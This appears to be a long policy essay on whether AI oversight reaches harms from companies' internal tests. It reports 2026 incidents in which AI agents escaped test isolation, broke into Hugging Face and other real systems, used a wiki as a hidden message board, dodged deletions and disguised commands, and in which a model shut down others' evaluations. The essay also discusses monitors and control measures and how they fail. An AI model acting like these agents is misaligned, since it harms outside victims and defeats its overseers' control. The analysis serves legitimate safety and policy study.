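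Most people who misuse an AI service resemble Parler's users more than they resemble a famous influencer. A fraudster does not need an audience on ChatGPT, because the victims are on WhatsApp or a dating site and can still be reached there after the fraudster changes models. Twitter's bans could reduce sharing among users who were not banned, because they no longer saw posts from the banned accounts they had followed. Closing one fraudster's AI account usually has no such effect on other fraudsters.

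Misuse can stop if other offenders depend on the person who loses the account. Suppose someone sells a scam-writing program to 200 fraudsters and runs it on a commercial model. A provider that closes the seller's account interrupts all 200, including those it has never identified. If the seller needs a month to rebuild the program on an open-weight model, the ban reduces each fraudster's activity for up to a month, or up to 200 months in total. Some customers will write their own messages or find another seller in the meantime, and the program may work just as well when it returns.

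## Does oversight of public services reach dangers inside AI companies?

Some of the most serious harm to outsiders in 2026 came from tests inside AI companies. These tests involved no customers and did not pass through the public service, so watching customers more closely or closing their accounts would not have protected the people harmed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they used an internal store of software packages to message one another and reach the internet.

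On 9 July an agent took control of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another AI company. Two days later, agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data, and obtained credentials for its messaging system. By 19 July agents had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the attacks did not affect its customers' data.

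OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They had found a way to generate the hidden codes anyway, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scoring program would also check their method. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the program did not check the method, so the attack, which no user had requested, could not have improved their scores.

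The investigation left out the agents' earlier escapes during training and the later break-in at OpenAI. To analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, the researchers relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The researchers acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

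### Victims with fewer resources

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. Smaller organisations had less chance of working out what had happened to them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a mostly inactive German programming wiki, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way to get around the deletions. Independent researchers uncovered the activity, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters reported it.

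Reports of this kind led the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, to search its own records. According to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, it found unapproved edits, some apparently meant to make a citation tool fetch data from other sites. Agents also tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking tool. They sent millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one Wikimedia service in May. The foundation found no sign that the agents had stolen information or used its sites to coordinate.

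Willison's *347 posts tagged “ai-ethics”* dates the first of the Wikipedia edits to 12 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Wikimedia complained that finding this activity took more effort than many small sites could manage, and asked AI companies to make their agents easy for websites to identify.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It found a fourth incident in August. An outside partner had built all the tests involved. The instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

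| Model | What it did | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in the public store for Python programs, then used stolen credentials to enter a database | 15 systems that installed the software, and the security company that owned the database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | The company and its users |
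| An internal research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real | The owners of the accounts |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | The owners of the systems |

A company's first report of an incident can be too lenient even when it discloses the incident promptly. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude often wrote in its reasoning that the internet was a simulation. It later judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from several points in the incident, with clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have relied so much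 on the model's own account of what it believed.

Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single agent that was working on its assigned task and did not try to hide its actions, so they were less alarming in that respect than OpenAI's. But the earliest took place in January, and the company did not discover it for seven months.

Government testers have had the same problem. Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 attempts at two hacking exercises and found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet. In the worst case, Willison recounts, Mythos 5 emailed software maintainers under false identities to get malicious code accepted. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. It believes nobody was harmed.

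### What the companies were watching

OpenAI already had tools that could probably have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but it was not using them on the ExploitGym tests. Its public products come with standing instructions, classifiers and an automatic reviewer of agents' actions. It left these off during the tests because it wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI also used *chain-of-thought monitoring* on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. In this kind of monitoring, an AI system reads the reasoning that a model writes as it works.

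People missed warnings too. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the board or understand its importance. Their repairs happened to erase it, but when the tests resumed, the agents built another. Better detection in May would have achieved little unless someone had passed the finding on.

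OpenAI says one of its own security alerts led it to the agents' activity on 19 July. But California's complaint says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. If California is right, the monitoring OpenAI had in place failed to reveal the problem.

OpenAI has since extended chain-of-thought monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. It temporarily paused one kind of training on its latest models and, as of late August, was still holding back its largest planned run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed five days later. Anthropic has increased its monitoring, isolated its tests more strongly, and set conditions for partners that run unreleased models without the usual safeguards against hacking.

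These changes matter more if companies keep their most capable models to themselves, because monitoring customers would reveal nothing about how those models behaved. California alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies had models much stronger than those available to the public, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

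### California's lawsuit and the European inquiry

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. He wants a judge to order changes in how it works and make it give up profits from risky practices (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

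California's suit against OpenAI rests on public nuisance, a doctrine that lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community, and on the state's unfair competition law. Both fit cases where the victims were never customers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising strict control of its tests while leaving out safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. No court has ruled on these claims.

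The European Commission, which can fine AI providers and demand access to their models, questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on 6 December that formal investigations could begin that month.

The Commission may not have the power to act on tests. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue this puts the companies' tests beyond the law. Supporters of an investigation reply that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that the act requires providers of the most capable models to assess risks that arise from developing them as well as from selling them.

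The first reply is uncertain because the companies meant the tests to be isolated. The exclusion may apply if it depends on how a test was designed, but probably does not if it depends on where the agents went, since they entered real companies' systems. The second reply avoids this problem, but it allows the Commission to examine how well a provider assessed its risks, which is narrower than punishing the provider for the break-in.

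### Did concern about products spread to companies?

Critch hoped that people uneasy about opaque products would go on to question opaque companies. Bonta's dealings with OpenAI fit this pattern. In September 2025, he and Delaware's attorney general told the company they were seriously concerned about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers (Associated Press, *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*, 2025). Fourteen months later, he sued the company over tests that involved no customers.

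Lawsuits about products had already begun to address conduct inside the company. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over the dangers of ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, also accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings.

However, this sequence does not show that one concern led to the other. The break-in would have attracted a prosecutor's attention even if nobody had complained about ChatGPT. Bonta also already had a reason to look at the company itself, because California supervises non-profit organisations and he was reviewing OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025. If one concern readily led to the other, the eight states that sued in October might also have raised internal testing, but by Boone's account their complaints are about children, bad medical advice and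 encouragement to violence or suicide.

Lawmakers had considered AI companies' internal use of their models before the break-in. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from such use. Critch wanted this kind of law, but it grew mainly out of fears of catastrophe rather than complaints about chatbots.

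Employees have also asked for outside control. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,324 people at leading AI companies, including some senior executives, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. Willison attributes their concern to competition between companies and to AI speeding up AI research. Critch predicted that employees would make demands like this, but their reasons seem to differ from the ones Critch expected.

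Daniel Filan, commenting on Critch's post in 2020, doubted that demands for accountability are reliably good. For example, established companies can capture their regulator and get lenient rules for themselves and strict ones for newcomers. Filan still thought that letting more people make demands of AI companies would probably reduce the risk of human extinction, because nearly everyone wants to survive and outsiders may judge the risk with less bias. The lawsuits of 2026 support both points. California's lawsuit directly addresses the safety of testing, while a victory for the other eight states might make ChatGPT safer for teenagers without changing how OpenAI tests an unreleased model.

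### Using public safeguards on internal work

The safeguards a company builds for its customers could still protect people from the company's own tests. After the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both checked whether their product safeguards would have worked. In a test OpenAI designed after the break-in, using ChatGPT's standard software and instructions could cut a model's tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. OpenAI's automatic reviewer would also have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. Anthropic found that the hacking classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth, and that the safeguards in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

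These results are encouraging, but the companies obtained them from incidents they already understood. The tools are also hard to reuse. A classifier that blocks hacking would ruin a test of hacking ability, so a monitor for such a test has to allow attacks on the practice target and stop attacks on anything else. The agents' reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews the reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the victims as simulated. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised some commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale.

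Anthropic's search for further incidents used a method similar to the one it uses on customers' accounts. A simple filter went through about 481 million transcripts and picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, which involved seven test runs, and nothing else as serious. At about one in every 69 million transcripts, the bad runs were too rare to find by reading a random sample. But the search came months after most of the damage, and to protect outsiders the company would have to spot such a run while it was still going.

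Existing reporting rules transfer less well. Nobody died or was injured in the Hugging Face attack, and the damage was far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. The law's clause on deception might have applied, since agents tried to falsify their records, but only if this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The EU's voluntary code fits better because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

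OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack a day after discovering it, but Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public. Hugging Face's chief executive also had enough influence to ask OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for defence, as ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports. The moderators of DseWiki had no such influence, and outsiders had to expose what happened to their site. Outside researchers also revealed a May attack on RubyGems, a public software repository, that OpenAI had not disclosed.

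The most useful report may have been OpenAI's public statement, because it led Anthropic to look for its own incidents and notify the victims. That depended on OpenAI being willing to publish and Anthropic being willing to search. At a Senate hearing in September, members of both parties suggested making AI companies liable for the damage their agents cause. Liability would give companies a stronger reason to search for incidents, but also a reason not to disclose what they find.

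### The case for separate rules

Critics of this approach would regulate internal use directly rather than wait for public oversight to reach it. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* compares AI companies with laboratories that study dangerous germs. A carmaker can test a faulty car on its own grounds without endangering the public, but a germ can escape from a laboratory. Similarly, an AI system that helps write its own security code might weaken that code. The article proposes that companies log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the records and investigate anything suspicious. It also predicts that companies will soon need systems that can intervene while a model is working.

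The events of July strengthen this argument, since OpenAI's safeguards were strongest where customers could see the results and weakest in the tests that harmed Hugging Face. A company with a limited number of safety engineers may assign them to products first, because faulty products bring complaints and lost sales. Strict release rules could make this worse by displacing risk into the company. If a finished model needs six more months to meet the release standard, the company's own staff may use it during that time without the protections that customers would get.

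However, OpenAI and Anthropic had already built product safeguards, so they could test them against the incidents within weeks. A company with no public service might have had no classifiers to adapt and would have made fewer public promises for California to cite in court. Product work seems to draw effort away from internal safety mainly when nobody requires the company to apply the results internally.

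Before a company runs a model with its usual safeguards off, a rule could require it to show that the test cannot reach outside systems, monitor the test as it runs, and name someone with the authority to stop it. Outsiders would also need a right to investigate failures. METR has called for independent inquiries into why agents misbehave, including whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehavior and whether the company's remedy would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, after a narrower one to establish the basic facts. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks.

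OpenAI has voluntarily adopted part of this. When one of its most severe alerts goes off, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive, and otherwise they should pause the activity. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so such a pause could have prevented most of it. But OpenAI's competitors do not have to adopt the same rule.

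## Is the benefit too indirect to rely on?

When a company adopts a good safety rule for itself, people outside the company benefit only if several other things go right. Critics can object that the spillover argument has too many steps, that the effort would do more good elsewhere, that accountability can itself do harm, and that visible oversight can make people careless.

### A chain of five steps

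Lasting protection can be unlikely even if every step towards it is plausible. If each of the five steps from harmful activity to lasting protection has an 80 per cent chance of holding, and the steps are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 3 per cent.

However, protection can reach outsiders by more than one route. A provider that discovers a fraud network can close its accounts, warn other companies and tell the police. If three routes each had an independent 33 per cent chance of working, there would be a 70 per cent chance that at least one did. But all three of these begin with the provider noticing the fraud. If they share that step and are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one works is

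0.8 × [1 − (1 − 0.8⁴)³] ≈ 64 per cent.

Adding more routes of this kind soon stops helping. Ten independent routes would give a 98 per cent chance of success, but ten that share the detection step can't exceed 80 per cent, because nobody can respond to a fraud that hasn't been detected. A route that starts with a different source of detection, such as the tip from WhatsApp about the Poipet network, helps more than another that relies on the same monitor.

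Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods of building AI systems that behave well. If ten safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10 per cent if they always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven methods and tentatively concluded that many causes of failure affect several of them. They left out monitoring, but considered it promising because it differs so much from the seven.

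Monitoring loses some of this advantage when the monitor is an AI model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about AI systems that write, defend and test software, cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as they become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. The paper also describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, who had AI coding agents write 48 versions of the same program using 23 models. Many versions failed in the same places. Two providers whose monitors run on similar models might likewise miss the same scam.

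The percentages for the five steps are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the chance that each step holds. The steps are also unlikely to be independent. A provider that spends enough to detect fraud well is probably more willing to act on what it finds, and if all five steps held or failed together, the chance of success would be 80 per cent instead of 33. The result also depends on how finely the argument is divided. Splitting each step in two and giving each half an 80 per cent chance would lower the result to 11 per cent, even if the facts were the same.

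Most of the steps can also succeed partially, which is why the formula for the spillover benefit multiplies shares of harm. The number of steps is a weak objection, because preventing even a third of the harm would be a very large benefit. It would be a strong objection if evidence showed that one step fails almost completely, for example that nearly all the harm moves to unmonitored services.

### Would direct work do more good?

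Pursuing a real benefit may still be a poor use of researchers' time. In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano argued for working on alignment, meaning getting an AI system to try to do what its user or developer wants. If researchers solved this problem for one person and one system, he said, existing institutions could handle much of the rest. Firms and governments could use the same techniques, and AI systems representing different people could deal with one another in markets or democracies.

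Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain, but he thought the best responses were to improve the institutions themselves and to make AI better at tasks that help guide society. He was mainly discussing computational social choice, the study of algorithms for making group decisions, but the same challenge applies to accountability. If AI did what its users wanted, and courts and regulators did their jobs, it is not obvious what research on accountability would add.

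Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on what each individual can do does not automatically make society healthier, and might bring a destructive outcome sooner. He thought AI systems also had to fit into society, which meant being transparent and visibly fair and beneficial. Otherwise, disputes over what the systems were doing would create political instability and competitive pressure. He considered such problems more likely to cause human extinction than individual systems that fail to do what their users or creators want.

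Which of them is right depends partly on who gets hurt. An AI that serves its user faithfully can make things worse for victims of fraud. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in AI and named them. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release this version. The model was well aligned with its user but not with its developer. Alignment therefore protects other people from misuse only if the developer wants to protect them and the system follows the developer's wishes over the user's.

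Christiano's argument is stronger for accidents involving agents. Nobody asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so agents that did what their developer wanted would not have attacked it. Critch's is stronger for harm that many obedient systems cause together, as in the overloaded ticket website example. Even in that case, a shared limit on traffic is closer to Christiano's institutional reform than to new technical research.

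The two kinds of research also overlap. Rohin Shah, another commenter, pointed out that the public often wants AI to have a property that is hard to define, such as fairness. Engineers then have to train a system to have that property and make sure the property holds in unfamiliar conditions. Both are alignment problems. Shah expected such methods to stop AI systems from deceiving people into thinking they were human, as the personas in the Chinese dating apps did in 2026.

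Koen Holtman, who had worked for a company that made medical equipment, doubted that oversight had to wait for research. Companies that sell diagnostic equipment containing AI must document every step of development and quality control. A regulator can audit these records and keep the product off the market if the process was not good enough. Holtman argued that governments could apply the same measures to other powerful AI systems without technical innovation. He therefore gave research on accountability a lower priority than Critch did, and preferred problems without an existing solution, such as how to build AI systems that accept correction.

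Later evidence supports Holtman on the basics. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and only OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored above 25 per cent for having a board committee explicitly responsible for AI safety. Companies in other industries have had auditors and risk committees for decades, so a shortage of research can't explain their absence at AI companies. The scores cover only written policies, and some companies may do more in practice. But a simple record of which tests ran without monitoring, if someone had read it, could have revealed the gap at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face.

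Paper trails are less useful against people trying to defeat a safeguard. Unlike a doctor, who has no reason to make a scanner fail, a fraudster looks for whatever the monitor misses, which a record of past tests may not reveal. Brundage and colleagues agree with Holtman that much can be borrowed from other fields. Companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and potential buyers, and an AI company could let part of an audit team read its most sensitive records on site. But Brundage and colleagues want research into stronger forms of assurance that no auditor can yet provide. Governments could introduce ordinary audits now and add those stronger checks as they become feasible.

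### Captured regulators and ill-informed rules

Daniel Filan's objection would apply even if accountability research were cheap and worked well. He thought Critch's post treated accountability as good by default, although many real demands for it are unjust or do little for human survival. He worried about regulatory capture by established companies, and also about rules written by people who know little about an activity and have no interest in allowing its legitimate forms. Filan expected most people to recognize the latter problem in either the abortion laws of conservative American states or the gun laws of liberal ones.

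Suppose a law requires every AI provider to have a review team on duty day and night, costing $10 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a provider that takes in $10 billion a year, but half for one that takes in $20 million. The small company may close, so the large one has a reason to support the law. Strangers may be no safer, because the small company's honest customers will move to the large provider while its fraudsters set up private models. Large companies would find it harder to use the law against smaller rivals if the duty increased with the number of users.

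A regulator can also lose its independence without anyone planning it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) examines the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. In both, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing employees had done much of the safety analysis on behalf of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. After decades of mostly successful cooperation, trust had replaced independent checks.

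Barkett and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, because companies write and enforce their own safety policies and employ most of the people who could judge them. They recommend outside evaluators who do not depend on the companies for money or access. Their model for this is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full.

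Filan and Critch disagreed most clearly about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Critch had praised it, despite its faults, for establishing that the public could bargain with technology companies over their use of data. Filan objected that the EU is not the same as the people of Europe. In his view, company boards and EU regulation serve different interests of different people, so whether the law is an improvement depends on its details. Critch answered that the law was valuable as a first step, because governments that had restricted access to personal data could later restrict what companies did with it, such as using it to manipulate people.

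Recent events give both of them some support. The European Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins because the AI Act already existed. Whether it can punish them for those tests may depend on how a research exemption is worded, the sort of detail that worried Filan. An early law can also be hard to correct if the companies it favours fight to keep it.

In the end, Critch accepted Filan's conclusion but rejected his analysis. Both hoped that researchers would help meet legitimate demands for accountability, and that nobody would assume a demand was legitimate just because someone made it. This matters for AI services because monitoring tools that can find fraudsters can also find dissidents.

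### False assurance and the dangerous valley

A sensible rule can still do harm if people trust it too much. Guest and colleagues warn that work on alignment can create a false sense of security, and much of what they describe could also happen with monitoring. People sometimes misjudge a particular system. In one experiment, human evaluators thought a robot had grasped an object when it had only put its hand between the object and the camera. Guest and colleagues also share Critch and Krueger's worry about safeguards that fail on more capable systems. Some companies may engage in "safety-washing", work meant more to make them look safe than to reduce risk.

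Monitoring can lose its benefit if potential victims take fewer precautions because of it. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks on small businesses and 200 succeed. Monitoring then stops 250 of the attacks, but the businesses hear about it and put off security repairs, so 30 per cent of the remaining attacks succeed instead of 20 per cent. That makes 225 successful attacks, 25 more than before. This seems unlikely to happen with ordinary scam victims, who rarely know that an AI provider is watching. Managers and regulators are more likely to relax because they read AI companies' safety reports.

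A run of good luck can have the same effect. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had recorded damage to rocket seals on earlier flights. According to Barkett and colleagues, NASA treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable, until the people urging caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. AI companies could treat uneventful releases in the same way. But if each release had a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, there would still be about a 60 per cent chance that ten in a row caused none. Barkett and colleagues chose well-documented disasters, so their cases show how safety standards slip but not how often this leads to disaster.

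Guest and colleagues describe another danger, which can arise even when everyone judges the risk correctly. A developer may keep a very dangerous system off the market because the system threatens the developer too. If safety work then makes the system somewhat less dangerous, releasing it may become worthwhile for the developer even though the risks to everyone else still outweigh the benefits. Guest and colleagues call this range of risk the "dangerous valley".

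Suppose a release is worth 10 to the developer and 20 to its users. A disaster would cost 1,000, of which the developer would bear 50.

| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected gain if it releases | Does it release? | Expected result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −10 | No | 0 |
| 10% | 5 | Yes | −70 |
| 1% | 9.5 | Yes | 20 |

The developer releases the system whenever the chance of disaster is below 20 per cent, but society as a whole gains from the release only if the chance is below 3 per cent. Monitoring that reduces the chance from 40 to 10 per cent therefore leaves people worse off, because the developer releases a system it would otherwise have withheld.

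This exposes a weakness in the formula for the spillover benefit, which compares a service with oversight to the same service without it. If the company would never have released the service without oversight, the right comparison is with no service at all, and the formula overstates the benefit.

In this example, the valley disappears if the developer has to bear at least a third of the cost of a disaster. Guest and colleagues suggest licences, which would let a government block a release that is profitable but too risky. They also want developers to stay able to change or withdraw a system after release, which rules out publishing its weights. But withdrawing a system is little use if the harm is immediate and irreversible.

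Critch and Christiano had a related disagreement about research on keeping AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions. Critch assumed that companies release a technology once it is reliable enough, so better methods mainly bring the release forward. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed, so they will release somewhat more reliable systems if reliability becomes easier to achieve.

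Critch's assumption weakens his own case for accountability. If a company releases a product as soon as its monitor catches 90 per cent of test attacks, better monitoring research lets the company release it earlier but doesn't make it any safer at release. The research would help outsiders more if it also led governments to require a higher standard, as Critch hoped it would.

Some evidence on false assurance has appeared since 2023. In April 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model so far on almost every measure, but probably also its greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes clients on more dangerous climbs. Anthropic's staff often gave the model more freedom than earlier models and checked on it less. On rare occasions, early versions behaved recklessly. When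 a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations that other people were running.

Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour safety test before letting staff use the model as an agent. The test found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, but it missed the most worrying behaviour, which was found only by monitoring later internal use. This is evidence for continuing to monitor a system after it passes a test. It is weaker evidence that oversight created the danger, because the model's greater ability was itself a reason to give it harder work and more freedom. Anthropic also shared the model with only a limited group of outside users and warned them not to use it where a reckless action could do lasting harm.

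### Relying on the benefit or counting it

How certain the benefit needs to be depends on the decision it is used to make. Suppose a better monitor costs 10, saves the provider and its customers 8, and has a one-in-three chance of preventing 15 worth of harm to strangers. The expected benefit is 8 plus 5, or 13, so the monitor is worth buying, and if strangers gain nothing, the loss is only 2. A rough guess about the spillover is enough for this decision. But a provider that ignores strangers' losses would not buy the monitor, so a government might have to require or subsidize it.

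The decision is very different if a bank considers dropping its own checks on suspicious payments because AI companies now look for scammers. If the AI companies miss a scammer, the bank's customers no longer have those checks to protect them. A 33 per cent chance of success would be far too low to justify that, and so would 64 per cent. A government that considered relying on AI companies' voluntary safety measures would also have weak grounds for doing so, because *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence that such measures work in the long term.

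Critch did not suggest that the spillover could replace other protections. If the bank keeps its checks, a scammer the AI company missed still has to get past them.
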